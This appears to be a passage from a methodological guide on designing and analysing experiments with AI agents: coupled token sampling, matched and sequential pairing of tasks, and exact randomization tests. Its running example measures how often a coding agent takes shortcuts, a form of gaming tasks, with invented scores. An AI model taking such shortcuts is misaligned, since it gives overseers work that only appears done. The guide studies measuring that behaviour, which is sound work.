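With language models, a shared seed may control less than it appears to. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded, using the same simulation seed in both arms. The seed fixed the starting conditions and the order in which the traders acted, but not the models' choice of words, so the arms could diverge before the treatment began.

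Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out how to share that randomness too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random. A common sampler picks the token *t* with the highest value of

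log p*t* + U*t*,

where p*t* is the token's probability and U*t* is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. In coupled generation, both models use the same values of U at every step.

Suppose the first model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the second gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If U is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, the totals (log probability plus U) are −0.21 and −0.42 in the first model and −0.06 and −0.70 in the second, so both pick A. If U is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the first model picks B (−0.31 against −0.02) and the second picks A (−0.16 against −0.30). Whenever the first model picks A, so does the second, because A is more likely in the second model. The two models therefore disagree in only 10% of draws, the difference between 0.7 and 0.6. With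 separate random numbers they would disagree in 46%, mostly by chance.

Each model still picks every token as often as it would on its own, so coupling makes the expected difference in their average scores easier to estimate without changing it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples than independent generation to reach the same typical error, about 0.034. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of itself, but was essentially zero for very different models.

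The savings were less consistent in other tests. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples in about 61% of pairs on school mathematics, 40% on the computer science questions and 32% on programming problems. An experiment with the logging sentence seems well suited to coupling, because both arms use the same model and their next-token probabilities may be close. But an agent's episode is far longer than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Once the two transcripts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different sentences, and the benefit probably fades.

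The experimenter must also control the sampler, which outside users of a commercial model often cannot do. *Agents of Discovery* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's API did not let users set a seed. When the arms use different models, coupling also requires them to share a token vocabulary.

Coupling can also make the sign-flip test inexact. Suppose scores of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely in both arms, but with shared random numbers the treated run scores one point higher for two thirds of the seeds and two points lower for the rest. The differences are then not symmetric about zero, so the test is not exact for the hypothesis that the treatment leaves the probabilities of the scores unchanged. This problem does not arise when the two runs use separate seeds and a coin decides which run gets which seed. It also does not arise for yes-or-no outcomes, because equal rates in the two arms make the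 differences symmetric.

### When coupling changes a ranking

Leaderboards often rank models by win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins when a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that coupling can change this ranking, even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, and each prompt has one preferred answer and one worse answer.

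| Model | Chance of preferred answer, first prompt | Chance of preferred answer, second prompt | Win rate, separate randomness | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 comes first and model 1 last when the models' randomness is separate, but model 1 comes first when it is coupled. The ranking changes because coupling removes the wins that a weaker model sometimes gets by luck. If one model has a chance *p* of giving the preferred answer and another has a chance *q*, the first beats the second at a rate of *p*(1 − *q*) with separate randomness. With coupling, the rate is *p* − *q*, or zero if *q* is larger. In this example, the coupled ranking matches the models' average chances of giving the preferred answer, which are 70%, 69% and 69.5%.

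The change was smaller with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave 500 questions from a public chatbot leaderboard to six Llama models, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate randomness, the 8-billion-parameter model and its lightly compressed copy were statistically tied for first place. Coupling put the uncompressed model alone in first place and did not change the order of the other four models.

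An experiment with one treatment and one control has less of this problem. If each prompt has only two possible answers, coupling removes the same number of chance wins from the treatment and the control, so the gap between their win counts stays the same. Coupling also doesn't change the difference in mean scores, so that difference is safer to report than a win rate.

### Showing the same agent both versions

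In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used same-prompt pairs to predict how customers would respond to advertising. An A/B test shows two versions of something, such as a web banner, to randomly chosen groups of customers. The researchers, who work at Amazon, simulated each of 67 past tests from a large online retailer with 1,000 AI agents. Each agent was a language model with the profile of a real customer from the original test. It saw both banners in random order and decided whether to click on each.

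When each agent saw both banners, standard errors were about 2.4 times smaller than when the agents were split between the banners. The share of tests in which the simulation correctly predicted the better banner rose from 65% to 70%. Pairing removes the differences between customers, but part of the gain in precision may come from collecting more answers, since 1,000 agents give 2,000 answers in the paired design. Doubling the number of answers would by itself cut the standard error by a factor of 1.4.

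The rise in accuracy is weak evidence, because five percentage points is about three of the 67 tests. Hut and Masoero also calculated that two repetitions of the same real test would agree on the better banner only 69% of the time, and that always predicting a win for the new banner would have been right 57% of the time. They concluded that 70% accuracy is not clear evidence that the simulation predicts anything. Pairing made the simulation's estimates more precise, but they still greatly overstated the real effects.

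This design works because the simulated customers have no memory between decisions, so seeing one banner doesn't affect how they respond to the other. If memory persists, the first run can influence the second, which is called carry-over. For example, a coding agent that keeps notes might find its solution from the first run and reuse it in the second. Randomizing the order of the runs does not remove this influence.

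### Tasks that can run only once

Carry-over is one reason to give each task only one run. Another is that real work often has lasting consequences. If the agent has to question the person who reported a bug, that person will not want to answer the same questions twice, and may answer differently the second time. Similarly, a customer can receive only one first reply from a support agent.

When all the tasks are known in advance, the engineer can sort the whole backlog into pairs before any task starts. The most useful covariates to match on are those that predict the outcome. For shortcuts, these might be the type of task, the quality of its tests and how often the agent took shortcuts on similar tasks in the past. Matching on something unrelated to shortcuts, such as the name of the person who filed the report, doesn't help and may worsen the matches on covariates that do predict them.

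Pairing the closest two items first can produce a worse set of pairs overall. Suppose four bug reports belong to categories in which the agent took shortcuts in 10%, 20%, 25% and 50% of past episodes. Pairing the closest two, 20% and 25%, leaves 10% with 50%, for a total gap of 45 percentage points. Pairing 10% with 20% and 25% with 50% reduces the total to 35. For a larger backlog, software can search for the set of pairs with the smallest total gap.

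Two similar tasks are never as close as two runs of the same task, so the pair differences will usually vary more. But pairing similar tasks lets 60 runs cover 60 different bugs, rather than the 30 covered when each task is run twice. This matters if the sentence works on only some kinds of bug.

Sometimes the company can still use same-prompt pairing by running a second copy of a real task in an isolated environment and discarding the copy's output. A coin flip determines which condition the real run gets, and the copy gets the other. This suits tasks that the agent can finish without outside help. If the real run involves a conversation with a colleague and the copy does not, the two episodes may differ too much to justify running the copy.

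### Tasks that arrive one at a time

In live use there may be no backlog to sort into pairs. Staff expect the agent to start when they send a request, so the engineer has to choose a condition before knowing what will arrive next. Long, expensive tasks are often paired as they arrive too. If an episode takes a day of computing, repeating it just for the experiment doubles its cost. Pairing it with another real task adds no runs, because the company needs both done anyway.

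The reservoir method of Kapelner and Krieger, which *Rematching on-the-fly* (2022) calls sequential matched randomization, suits episodes that arrive one at a time. A new task gets the opposite condition to a similar task in the reservoir. If none is similar enough, a coin flip decides its condition.

When tasks are paired as they arrive, the two episodes in a pair may run days apart, and the company might update the model in between. The update makes the pair difference noisier but does not favour either condition, because a coin toss decided which condition ran first. Matches also tend to be looser than in a sorted backlog, since each new task can be paired only with those already waiting. Some tasks are never matched, but they still provide information about the effect, and Kapelner and Krieger's estimate combines them with the matched pairs.

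If requests can wait a few hours, the engineer can avoid some of these losses by holding the day's non-urgent tasks until the evening and sorting them into pairs before tossing any coins. Only the urgent tasks then need matching on arrival.

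## Allocating episodes to pairs as they arrive

To match tasks as they arrive, the software that starts the agent needs a rule for finding the most similar earlier task and checking whether the two are similar enough to pair. Kapelner and Krieger published such a rule in 2014, and most later methods change one part of it.

### The 2014 rule

Before the first task arrives, the engineer chooses *p* covariates and a matching threshold λ, such as 10%. The software then does the following for each new task:

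1. If the task is among the first *p*, or if the reservoir is empty, toss a coin for its condition and put it in the reservoir.
2. Otherwise, measure its distance from every task in the reservoir and find the nearest one.
3. If the nearest task is within a cutoff distance, pair the two. The new task gets the opposite condition, and its partner leaves the reservoir.
4. If the nearest task is too far away, toss a coin for the new task and add it to the reservoir.

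A task that is matched to an earlier one gets no coin toss of its own. But the earlier task's toss was fair, so both tasks had an even chance of getting the sentence about logging.

The distance should not depend on the units. If the engineer measured code in lines and past shortcut rates in percent, the lines would swamp the percentages. Kapelner and Krieger use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the covariate varies and allows for correlation between covariates. Its square is

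D² = (x_new − x_old)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x_new − x_old),

where x_new and x_old are the lists of the two tasks' covariates, and S is the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) of all the tasks so far, including the new one. If the covariates are uncorrelated, D² is simply each squared difference divided by that covariate's variance, added up.

The threshold λ sets the cutoff. Two tasks picked at random should be closer than the cutoff with probability λ. For normally distributed covariates, this means pairing the new task with its nearest neighbour if

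D² ≤ [2*p*(*t* − 1)/(*t* − *p*)] × F,

where *t* is the number of tasks so far and F is the value that an F distribution with *p* and *t* − *p* degrees of freedom falls below with probability λ. With two covariates and λ = 10%, the cutoff for D² is 0.94 at the third task and 0.47 at the twelfth, and it approaches 0.42. At that limit, two tasks that differ in only one of two uncorrelated covariates can be up to 0.65 standard deviations apart.

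### How many tasks wait

Kapelner and Krieger estimated the size of the reservoir using a simplified version with one covariate. They divided the covariate's range into 1/λ cells (ten when λ = 10%), each equally likely to receive the next task, and paired tasks that landed in the same cell. Each arrival either fills an empty cell or empties a full one, so in the long run each cell is full half the time. The long-run average number of waiting tasks is therefore 1/(2λ), or 5 when λ = 10%.

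With a threshold of 10%, about five tasks end up without a partner, whether 100 arrive or 10,000. A threshold of 5% doubles the number to ten, and a threshold of 20% halves it to 2.5 but allows looser matches. In Kapelner and Krieger's simulations, the choice between 5% and 20% made little difference, and 10% did best.

### Twelve tasks

Suppose the engineer matches on two covariates. One is the agent's past shortcut rate on similar tasks, taken from logs that predate the experiment. The other is the size of the code module the request concerns, in hundreds of lines. The threshold is 10%. The tasks and scores below are invented, and "nearest" is the closest task in the reservoir, with its D² in brackets.

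| Task | Past shortcut rate (%) | Module size (hundreds of lines) | Nearest | Cutoff for D² | Result | Condition | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | – | – | Coin | Sentence | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 11 | – | – | Coin | Control | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 1 and 2 (4.00) | 0.94 | Coin | Control | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 1 (4.37) | 0.67 | Coin | Sentence | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | 1 (0.20) | 0.58 | Pair A, with 1 | Control | 2 |
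| 6 | 32 | 7 | 3 (0.22) | 0.54 | Pair B, with 3 | Sentence | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 4 (0.94) | 0.52 | Coin | Control | 1 |
| 8 | 42 | 3 | 2 (3.69) | 0.50 | Coin | Sentence | 3 |
| 9 | 22 | 13 | 4 (0.06) | 0.49 | Pair C, with 4 | Control | 4 |
| 10 | 34 | 18 | 2 (3.23) | 0.48 | Coin | Sentence | 5 |
| 11 | 38 | 4 | 8 (0.12) | 0.47 | Pair D, with 8 | Control | 7 |
| 12 | 10 | 13 | 7 (0.13) | 0.47 | Pair E, with 7 | Sentence | 0 |

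Task 5 is the first to find a partner. Its past shortcut rate is 4 points higher than task 1's, and its module is 100 lines smaller. Among the first five tasks, the rates have a variance of 255.2 and the sizes 23.3, with a covariance of 36.1. With two covariates, the formula gives

D² = (23.3 × 4² + 2 × 36.1 × 4 × 1 + 255.2 × 1²) / (255.2 × 23.3 − 36.1²) = 0.20.

So far, larger modules have tended to have higher shortcut rates. Task 5 has a higher rate but a smaller module than task 1, so accounting for this correlation increases the D² between them. Without it, D² would be only 0.11.

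Task 7 is closest to task 4, but their past rates differ by 14 points and D² is above the cutoff, so both stay unpaired for now. Two arrivals later, task 9 is a much better match for task 4. A threshold of 20% would have paired task 7 with task 4 immediately, and later task 12 with task 9, whose rates differ by 12 points. There would still have been five pairs, but two of them would have been much less closely matched.

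The five pair differences, A to E, are −2, −1, −3, −4 and −1. Task 10, which had the sentence, and task 2, which did not, remain unpaired. Most experiments of this size would leave more than two tasks unpaired. In the ten-cell version, an average of 4.7 tasks are unpaired after twelve arrivals.

### Choosing the cutoff differently

The 2014 rule starts matching almost immediately, when the reservoir holds few tasks to match with a new one. Kapelner and Krieger's *A Matching Procedure for Sequential Experiments* (2020) recommends assigning the first 35% of units by coin flip. The larger reservoir gives closer matches but fewer of them. Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% makes up for the smaller number, and the two changes together led to more matches with almost no loss of match quality.

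A fixed threshold also ignores how many tasks are still to come. Early on, the software can afford to wait for a better partner, but near the end a loose match may be the only one left. *Rematching on-the-fly*, by Jonathan Chipman, Lindsay Mayberry and Robert Greevy, recalculates the threshold at each arrival as

λ = (U − 1)/(U + R − 1),

where U is the number of unpaired tasks, including the new one, and R is the number still expected. This is the fraction of the new task's possible partners that have already arrived. With six unpaired tasks and 45 to come, the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. With ten to come, it is 5/15, or 33%. Once there are at least as many unpaired tasks as tasks to come, the cutoff disappears and each newcomer pairs with its nearest neighbour.

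That formula requires a planned total, which the engineer may not have if the experiment runs for a month rather than for a set number of tasks. Morrison (2025), in *Reservoir Designs for Online Paired Experiments*, proposes a cutoff that depends only on the number of arrivals so far. The software rescales each covariate to a standard deviation of 1 and pairs a new task with its nearest neighbour if the ordinary straight-line distance is below about

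*t*^(−1/(2*d*)),

where *d* is the number of covariates. With two covariates, this radius is 0.32 after 100 arrivals and 0.1 after 10,000.

The radius shrinks slowly enough that the reservoir grows more slowly than the number of arrivals. Any two tasks still waiting must be at least one radius apart, since otherwise the later one would have been paired when it arrived. Only a limited number of points fit in the space at that spacing, and with this radius the limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of arrivals. The unmatched share therefore falls towards zero while the pairs become closer. Under the 2014 rule the reservoir stays small, but the average distance within pairs stops falling because the cutoff levels off.

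### Sorting tasks into cells

*Pigeonhole Design* (Zhao and Zhou, 2022) divides the covariates' range into a grid of cells instead of using distances between tasks. When a task lands in a cell with equal numbers of treated and control tasks, a coin flip decides its condition. Otherwise, it gets the condition with fewer tasks in that cell. The software only has to keep two counts per cell.

Dividing the twelve tasks above at a 25% shortcut rate and at 800 lines gives four cells, and every task gets paired. But task 2 is paired with task 10, although their past rates are 50% and 34% and their modules differ by 700 lines. A grid can also put two tasks with rates of 24% and 26% in different cells. Smaller cells give closer pairs but leave more tasks unpaired. For a single covariate, Zhao and Zhou recommend about *T*^(2/3) cells for *T* tasks, or 100 cells for 1,000 tasks.

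Their design also requires the two groups to be the same size. It ignores the covariates for the last few arrivals (ten out of 1,000 in this case) and assigns them to even out the group sizes. This last stage may be unnecessary, because versions without it did about as well in simulations, and often slightly better.

Grids suit covariates with only a few values, such as whether a task comes with its own tests. A yes-or-no covariate needs just two cells, and every pair then matches on it exactly. Mahalanobis distance can give a rare property too much weight. If 5% of tasks have a property, its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so a difference in that property alone adds about 21 to D² when the covariates are uncorrelated. A task with the property could then never pair with one that lacks it, even if the property had no bearing on shortcuts.

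### Batches and second thoughts

If several tasks arrive together, the order in which the software handles them can determine which ones pair. *Rematching on-the-fly* avoids this by considering all the new tasks together with the reservoir and choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance, subject to the cutoff. A new task that pairs with a waiting one gets the opposite condition. When two new tasks pair with each other, the software flips a coin to choose which one gets the sentence.

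Chipman and his co-authors also let the software break up earlier pairs when a better partner arrives. Suppose a loose threshold had paired task 7 with task 4. When task 9 arrives, the software can pair it with task 4 instead, and task 7 waits again until task 12 arrives. Tasks 4 and 7 keep their conditions because they have already started. The software only changes which tasks count as a pair, and it never pairs two tasks that had the same condition.

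Re-pairing makes it harder to work out which other assignments the design could have produced, and the exact test depends on knowing them. Batching alone does not cause this problem.

### Learning which covariates matter

The rules so far put the covariates on a common scale and weight them equally, whether or not they predict the score. Kapelner and Krieger's 2020 method uses the scores of earlier units to estimate how much each covariate matters.

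At each arrival, the software fits a separate regression of the earlier scores on each covariate and records R², the share of the variation in scores that the covariate explains. It divides each R² by the sum of all the R² values to get that covariate's weight. If past rate has an R² of 0.30 and module size 0.10, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The distance between two tasks is the weighted sum of their squared differences on the covariates. To set the cutoff, the software draws many random pairs of earlier tasks and finds the distance that 10% of them fall below, so this version does not assume that the covariates are normally distributed. A second version uses stepwise regression, which avoids double-counting correlated covariates.

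Early weights can be badly wrong. Kapelner and Krieger replayed a trial of a drug for painful bladder syndrome, with 19 covariates. By the end of one run with 168 patients, the patient's initial pain had about 60% of the weight. But when matching began at the 18th patient in a run with 50, the method gave extra weight to employment and mental quality of life, which had little to do with the outcome. With fewer than about 40 patients, equal weights worked better.

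The method also needs scores to come back quickly. If a reviewer takes a week to read each transcript, most of the recent scores will be missing when the next task arrives. Kapelner and Krieger suggest updating the weights in blocks, or whenever new scores become available. If a company has old logs, it is easier to estimate the weights from those and fix them before the experiment. This avoids the noisy start and keeps the pairs from depending on the experiment's results, a dependence that can complicate the exact test.

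### Covariates for coding tasks

The best possible covariate is a single number. Morrison's variance formula shows that what matters is how close the two tasks are in

g = E[Y(1) + Y(0) | covariates],

the sum of their expected scores with and without the sentence. If every task has a partner, a pair adds (g₁ − g₂)² to the variance, on top of the chance variation that no matching can remove. A bug fix and a database migration can therefore make a good pair if the agent is equally prone to shortcuts on both.

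Nobody knows g exactly, but a baseline model's failure rate is a natural estimate. The baseline could be the current agent before the change, an older version or a cheaper model. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses results from earlier models for a related purpose, choosing questions for a new model. For live tasks, the engineer can use the current agent's past failure rate on similar tasks, if there are enough of them. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from ten episodes has a standard error of 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the 14-point standard deviation of the rates in the twelve-task example. With 100 episodes, the standard error falls to 4 points.

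Matching on task family, such as bug fixes, new features or migrations, guards against errors in the estimated rate. The engineer can require an exact match by keeping a separate reservoir for each family. But if about five tasks remain in each reservoir, eight families leave about 40 tasks unmatched. That hardly matters among 2,000 tasks but is a serious loss among 100, so it is better to merge small families.

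Length is also easy to measure, but the engineer has to use a measure known before the episode starts, such as the size of the module or of the request. The length of the transcript is unsuitable because the sentence about logging might change it. A logarithmic scale is usually sensible, since the difference between 100 and 200 lines probably matters more than the difference between 5,000 and 5,100.

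Pairs should also match exactly on model version. When the company updates the agent, the engineer can close the old reservoir and start a new one, so that no pair mixes two versions. Under the 2014 rule at 10%, this loses about five potential partners per update.

Matching on many covariates can work less well than matching on a few. Kapelner and Krieger replayed an online experiment in which 168 people said what they would pay for a beer from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Matching on most of the recorded covariates reduced the sample size needed by about 5%, while matching on the four most predictive ones reduced it by 36%. They had picked those four using the same data, so a real experiment would probably gain less. In a replay of the diabetes trial REACH, *Rematching on-the-fly* found that using every covariate instead of three main ones raised the power of some versions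 of sequential matching and lowered that of others.

### Why raw embeddings match badly

The text of a request contains far more information than its length and family. A language model can turn the text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Using the whole list as covariates to find the closest text works poorly, because with so many dimensions almost every task is far from every other.

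Matches within Morrison's radius quickly become rare as covariates are added. After 10,000 arrivals, the radius is 0.1 with two covariates and 0.63 with ten. This increase doesn't make up for the greater distance between two random tasks, which is typically 4.4 instead of 1.8 if the covariates are independent and normally distributed. Under those conditions, the rule with ten covariates would form only about five pairs among all 10,000 tasks. With that many covariates, the promised small reservoir appears only in vastly larger experiments.

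With 1,000 covariates, the 2014 rule would still produce pairs, because its cutoff always admits 10% of random pairs, but the matched tasks would be only slightly more alike than two random tasks. In a long experiment, the largest D² the rule accepts is about a tenth of the average for two random tasks with two covariates, about half with ten, and 94% with 1,000. The rule also could not begin matching until more than 1,000 tasks had arrived, because S has no inverse before then.

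A better pairing rule cannot solve this in general. Cytrynbaum (2026), in *The Limits of Experimental Design*, notes that with *d* covariates, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about 2^*d* times as many units, or four times as many with two covariates and 1,024 times with ten. He also proves that no pairing method can guarantee that the excess variance shrinks faster than *n*^(−2/*d*) for *n* units, even if all the units are present from the start and the outcome is linear in the covariates. The excess variance is the gap between an experiment's variance and the lowest variance its covariates allow. For 10,000 units, *n*^(−2/*d*) is 0.0001 with two covariates and 0.16 with ten.

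These are worst-case results. If only two or three features of the text affect shortcuts, the engineer can extract them and match on those alone. One method is principal components, the few combinations of the numbers that vary most from task to task. Morrison used the first three in a simulation based on advertising data with twelve covariates. But the combinations that vary most may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Kapelner and Krieger found that a version using distances computed from principal components did worse than their simple weights on the original covariates.

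A safer method is to reduce the text to one prediction of the outcome. The engineer could train a small model on old logs to predict the shortcut score from the embedding, and match on its prediction. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how to use a language model instead. When the researchers asked a model to predict each person's outcome separately, its answers were too similar to be useful. They then asked it which of two people was more likely to have the outcome, such as committing another crime, and turned its answers to many such questions into a score for each person. For coding tasks, the engineer would ask which of two requests is more likely to lead the agent to take a shortcut, then check the scores against old logs to see whether they predict shortcuts.

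### Use so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have matched AI episodes as they arrived. The closest published practice is ordinary randomization of live conversations. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of a software agent by randomly assigning one to each new conversation. A conversation kept its version when the user returned to it, but the same user could get another version in a new conversation. Each comparison ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 user ratings per version. Such a study could probably use sequential matching, with the type of request and the user's past ratings as covariates.

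The lack of examples does not mean that anyone tried the method on AI systems and found that it worked poorly. Researchers who test models on benchmarks can usually run the same prompt twice, so they don't need it. Companies with many users often assign each one by an independent coin toss, which Morrison attributes partly to wanting results that are easy to interpret. *Matched-Pair Experimental Design with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) presents a related method for a different problem, choosing which pairs to enrol from a large pool when the treatment works only for some people.

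The REACH trial enrolled 512 people with type 2 diabetes to test text messages meant to help them manage their condition. Staff sent new participants' details to a statistician, who matched and randomized them in weekly batches. Laboratory results for blood sugar often arrived too late for matching, so the software estimated the missing values from the other covariates and replaced them with the real ones for later matching. An engineer could handle a missing module size the same way.

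Free packages for the statistical language R implement these methods. *SeqExpMatch*, on CRAN, includes the 2014 rule, both versions of the method that learns weights, and the randomization test. Chipman and his co-authors used nbpMatching for batches and re-pairing. With either package, the engineer should store each task's covariates, its partner and every coin toss as they occur, because the exact test has to reproduce the software's assignment procedure.

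## Computing the exact test

An engineer who has recorded the pairs, the coin tosses and the scores can compute the exact test with arithmetic alone. For the twelve coding tasks that the software matched on arrival, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Sixty-four arrangements

The software formed five pairs, with differences of −2, −1, −3, −4 and −1. Of the two unmatched tasks, task 10 included the sentence about logging and scored 5, while task 2 omitted it and scored 8, a difference of −3.

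Under the sharp null, the twelve scores stay the same however the coins fall, so the signs of the five pair differences can come out in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The two unmatched tasks had separate tosses. Exactly one of them got the sentence, and it was equally likely to be either, so their difference could have been −3 or +3. This makes 32 × 2 = 64 equally likely arrangements. The count assumes that the tosses don't affect which pairs form, which is true of the 2014 rule because it uses only covariates, but not of every design.

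The engineer needs a single number that combines the pairs with the two unmatched tasks. A weighted average will do, if the engineer fixes the weights before seeing the scores. Weighting by the number of episodes gives

(10/12) × (−2.2) + (2/12) × (−3) = −2.33,

where −2.2 is the mean of the five pair differences. These weights treat the unmatched tasks as a sixth pair, so the estimate is the sum of all six differences, −14, divided by six. Here are the 64 arrangements, sorted by the size of that sum regardless of its sign.

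| Size of the sum | Arrangements | Share with a sum at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.281 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 8 | 1.000 |

Only the actual arrangement and its mirror image reach 14, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

The choice of weights makes no difference here, because all six differences are negative and any positive weights put the actual arrangement at the extreme. It would matter if the result were less one-sided. If the second pair's difference had been +1 instead of −1, the p-value would be 6/64 (0.094) with the weights above, and 8/64 (0.125) if the unmatched difference had only a quarter of the weight of a pair difference. An engineer who tried several weightings and reported the smallest p-value would lose the guarantee on false positives.

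The unmatched tasks help only because they had different conditions. If task 10's toss had also made it a control, there would be no treated score to compare with the control scores and nothing to swap. That would leave only the 32 arrangements of the pairs and a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. This had a 50% chance of happening, so whether the result could reach the 5% level depended on a single toss.

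Kapelner and Krieger use the same approach for larger reservoirs. Their test keeps the number of treated units in the reservoir fixed and shuffles which units they are. This is valid because, given that number, the tosses were equally likely to pick any group of that size. Ferman and Finamor (2026), in *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage*, give a more general rule. The analyst discards any assignment for which the statistic cannot be calculated, such as one with no controls, and the guarantee then covers experiments whose actual assignment allowed the calculation.

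### Weighting by variance

In a larger experiment, the data can show how much weight each part deserves. Kapelner and Krieger's combined estimate is

[S²_R × D̄ + S²_D × (Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C)] / (S²_R + S²_D),

where D̄ is the mean pair difference, and Ȳ_T and Ȳ_C are the mean scores of the treated and control units in the reservoir. S²_D is the estimated variance of D̄, and S²_R is the estimated variance of Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C. Each part's weight is the other part's variance, so the more precise part counts for more.

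For *m* pairs with differences D*i*, and a reservoir of *n*_T treated and *n*_C control units, the two variances are

S²_D = Σ(D*i* − D̄)² / [*m*(*m* − 1)]

S²_R = [Q / (*n*_T + *n*_C − 2)] × (1/*n*_T + 1/*n*_C),

where Q adds up the squared distance of each reservoir score from the mean of its own group.

Suppose 20 pairs have a mean difference of −1.5 with a variance of 0.1, and ten unmatched tasks have a difference of −2.5 with a variance of 0.9. The pairs get 90% of the weight, and the combined estimate is −1.6.

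This formula does not work for the twelve tasks because the reservoir has only one treated and one control task, which makes both Q and its divisor zero. Kapelner and Krieger ignore the reservoir whenever it has fewer than two treated or fewer than two control units, which would give a p-value of 0.0625 here. Fixed weights are therefore useful in very small experiments, where one extra comparison can halve the smallest possible p-value.

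The software must recalculate both variances for every arrangement, as Ferman and Finamor also stress. In the twelve-task example, the squares of the five pair differences add up to 31 whatever their signs, but S²_D is 0.34 in the actual arrangement and 1.54 in one where the positive and negative differences almost cancel. If the software used 0.34 for every arrangement, it would compare the actual result with values that the other arrangements would never have produced.

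The statistic can also adjust for differences that remain after matching. For example, task 5 had a slightly higher past shortcut rate than its partner, task 1. In their later paper, Kapelner and Krieger recommend fitting one regression of the pair differences on the differences in covariates, fitting another within the reservoir, and combining the two estimated effects by variance as before. The test remains exact even if the regression fits the scores poorly, because the p-value comes from repeating the whole calculation under every arrangement.

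### Too many arrangements to list

An experiment with *m* pairs and *n*_R unmatched units, *n*_T of them treated, has

2^*m* × C(*n*_R, *n*_T)

arrangements, where C(*n*_R, *n*_T) is the number of ways to choose the treated units in the reservoir. For 20 pairs and ten unmatched units, four of them treated, this is 1,048,576 × 210, or about 220 million. With 40 pairs it is about 230 trillion.

Software therefore draws a random sample of *B* arrangements. For each one, it tosses a new coin for every pair and shuffles the conditions in the reservoir. If *c* of the *B* arrangements give a statistic at least as extreme as the actual one, the p-value is

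(*c* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

The extra 1s count the actual arrangement as one of the possibilities. Under the sharp null, the actual arrangement and the *B* random ones all come from the same set with the same probabilities. So when the software ranks all *B* + 1 results, the actual one is equally likely to take any place, apart from ties, and has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. *B* = 9,999 is convenient because it makes the denominator 10,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions.

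Many researchers have instead used *c*/*B*, which is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from the full list but produces too many false positives at the usual significance levels (Phipson and Smyth, 2010, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*). At the 5% level, the false-positive rate is 9.5% with 20 random arrangements and 5.1% with 1,000.

The error matters more when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random arrangements each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had an effect, and these would stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. An engineer who tests one instruction against hundreds of behaviours could make the same mistake.

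Random sampling also makes the p-value vary from one run to the next. With 9,999 sampled arrangements and a p-value near 0.05, the standard error is about 0.002, so two runs can fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. The written plan should fix *B* and the random seed so that nobody can rerun the test until it gives a smaller p-value. When there are only a few thousand possible arrangements, it is simpler to list them all.

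Rounding can make the p-value too small by causing the software to miss ties. Two arrangements with the same estimate may differ in the fifteenth decimal place because the computer added the numbers in a different order. The software should therefore count any estimate within a tiny margin of the actual result as a tie.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose the reviewer records only whether an episode contained any shortcut. Each pair difference is then +1, 0 or −1. Pairs with a difference of 0 are concordant: both episodes contained a shortcut or neither did. Reversing the toss for these pairs leaves the difference at 0, so only the discordant pairs affect the p-value.

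Take 40 pairs, of which 25 are concordant. In 12 of the other 15, only the control episode contained a shortcut, and in 3 only the treated one did. If the sentence had no effect on any episode, each of the 15 discordant pairs was equally likely to fall either way, so the number in which the treated episode took the shortcut follows the distribution of heads in 15 fair coin tosses. The chance of three or fewer heads is

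(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 = 0.0176.

Twelve or more heads is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.035. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It is the sign-flip test applied to yes-or-no outcomes. Enumerating all 2⁴⁰ arrangements of the 40 pairs would give the same p-value, because each pattern of the 15 discordant pairs appears 2²⁵ times among them.

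The concordant pairs still affect the estimated size of the effect. With 40 pairs, the sentence reduced the share of episodes with a shortcut by an estimated 9/40, or 22.5 percentage points. With 400 pairs and the same 15 discordant, the p-value would still be 0.035, but the estimated reduction would be only 2.25 points.

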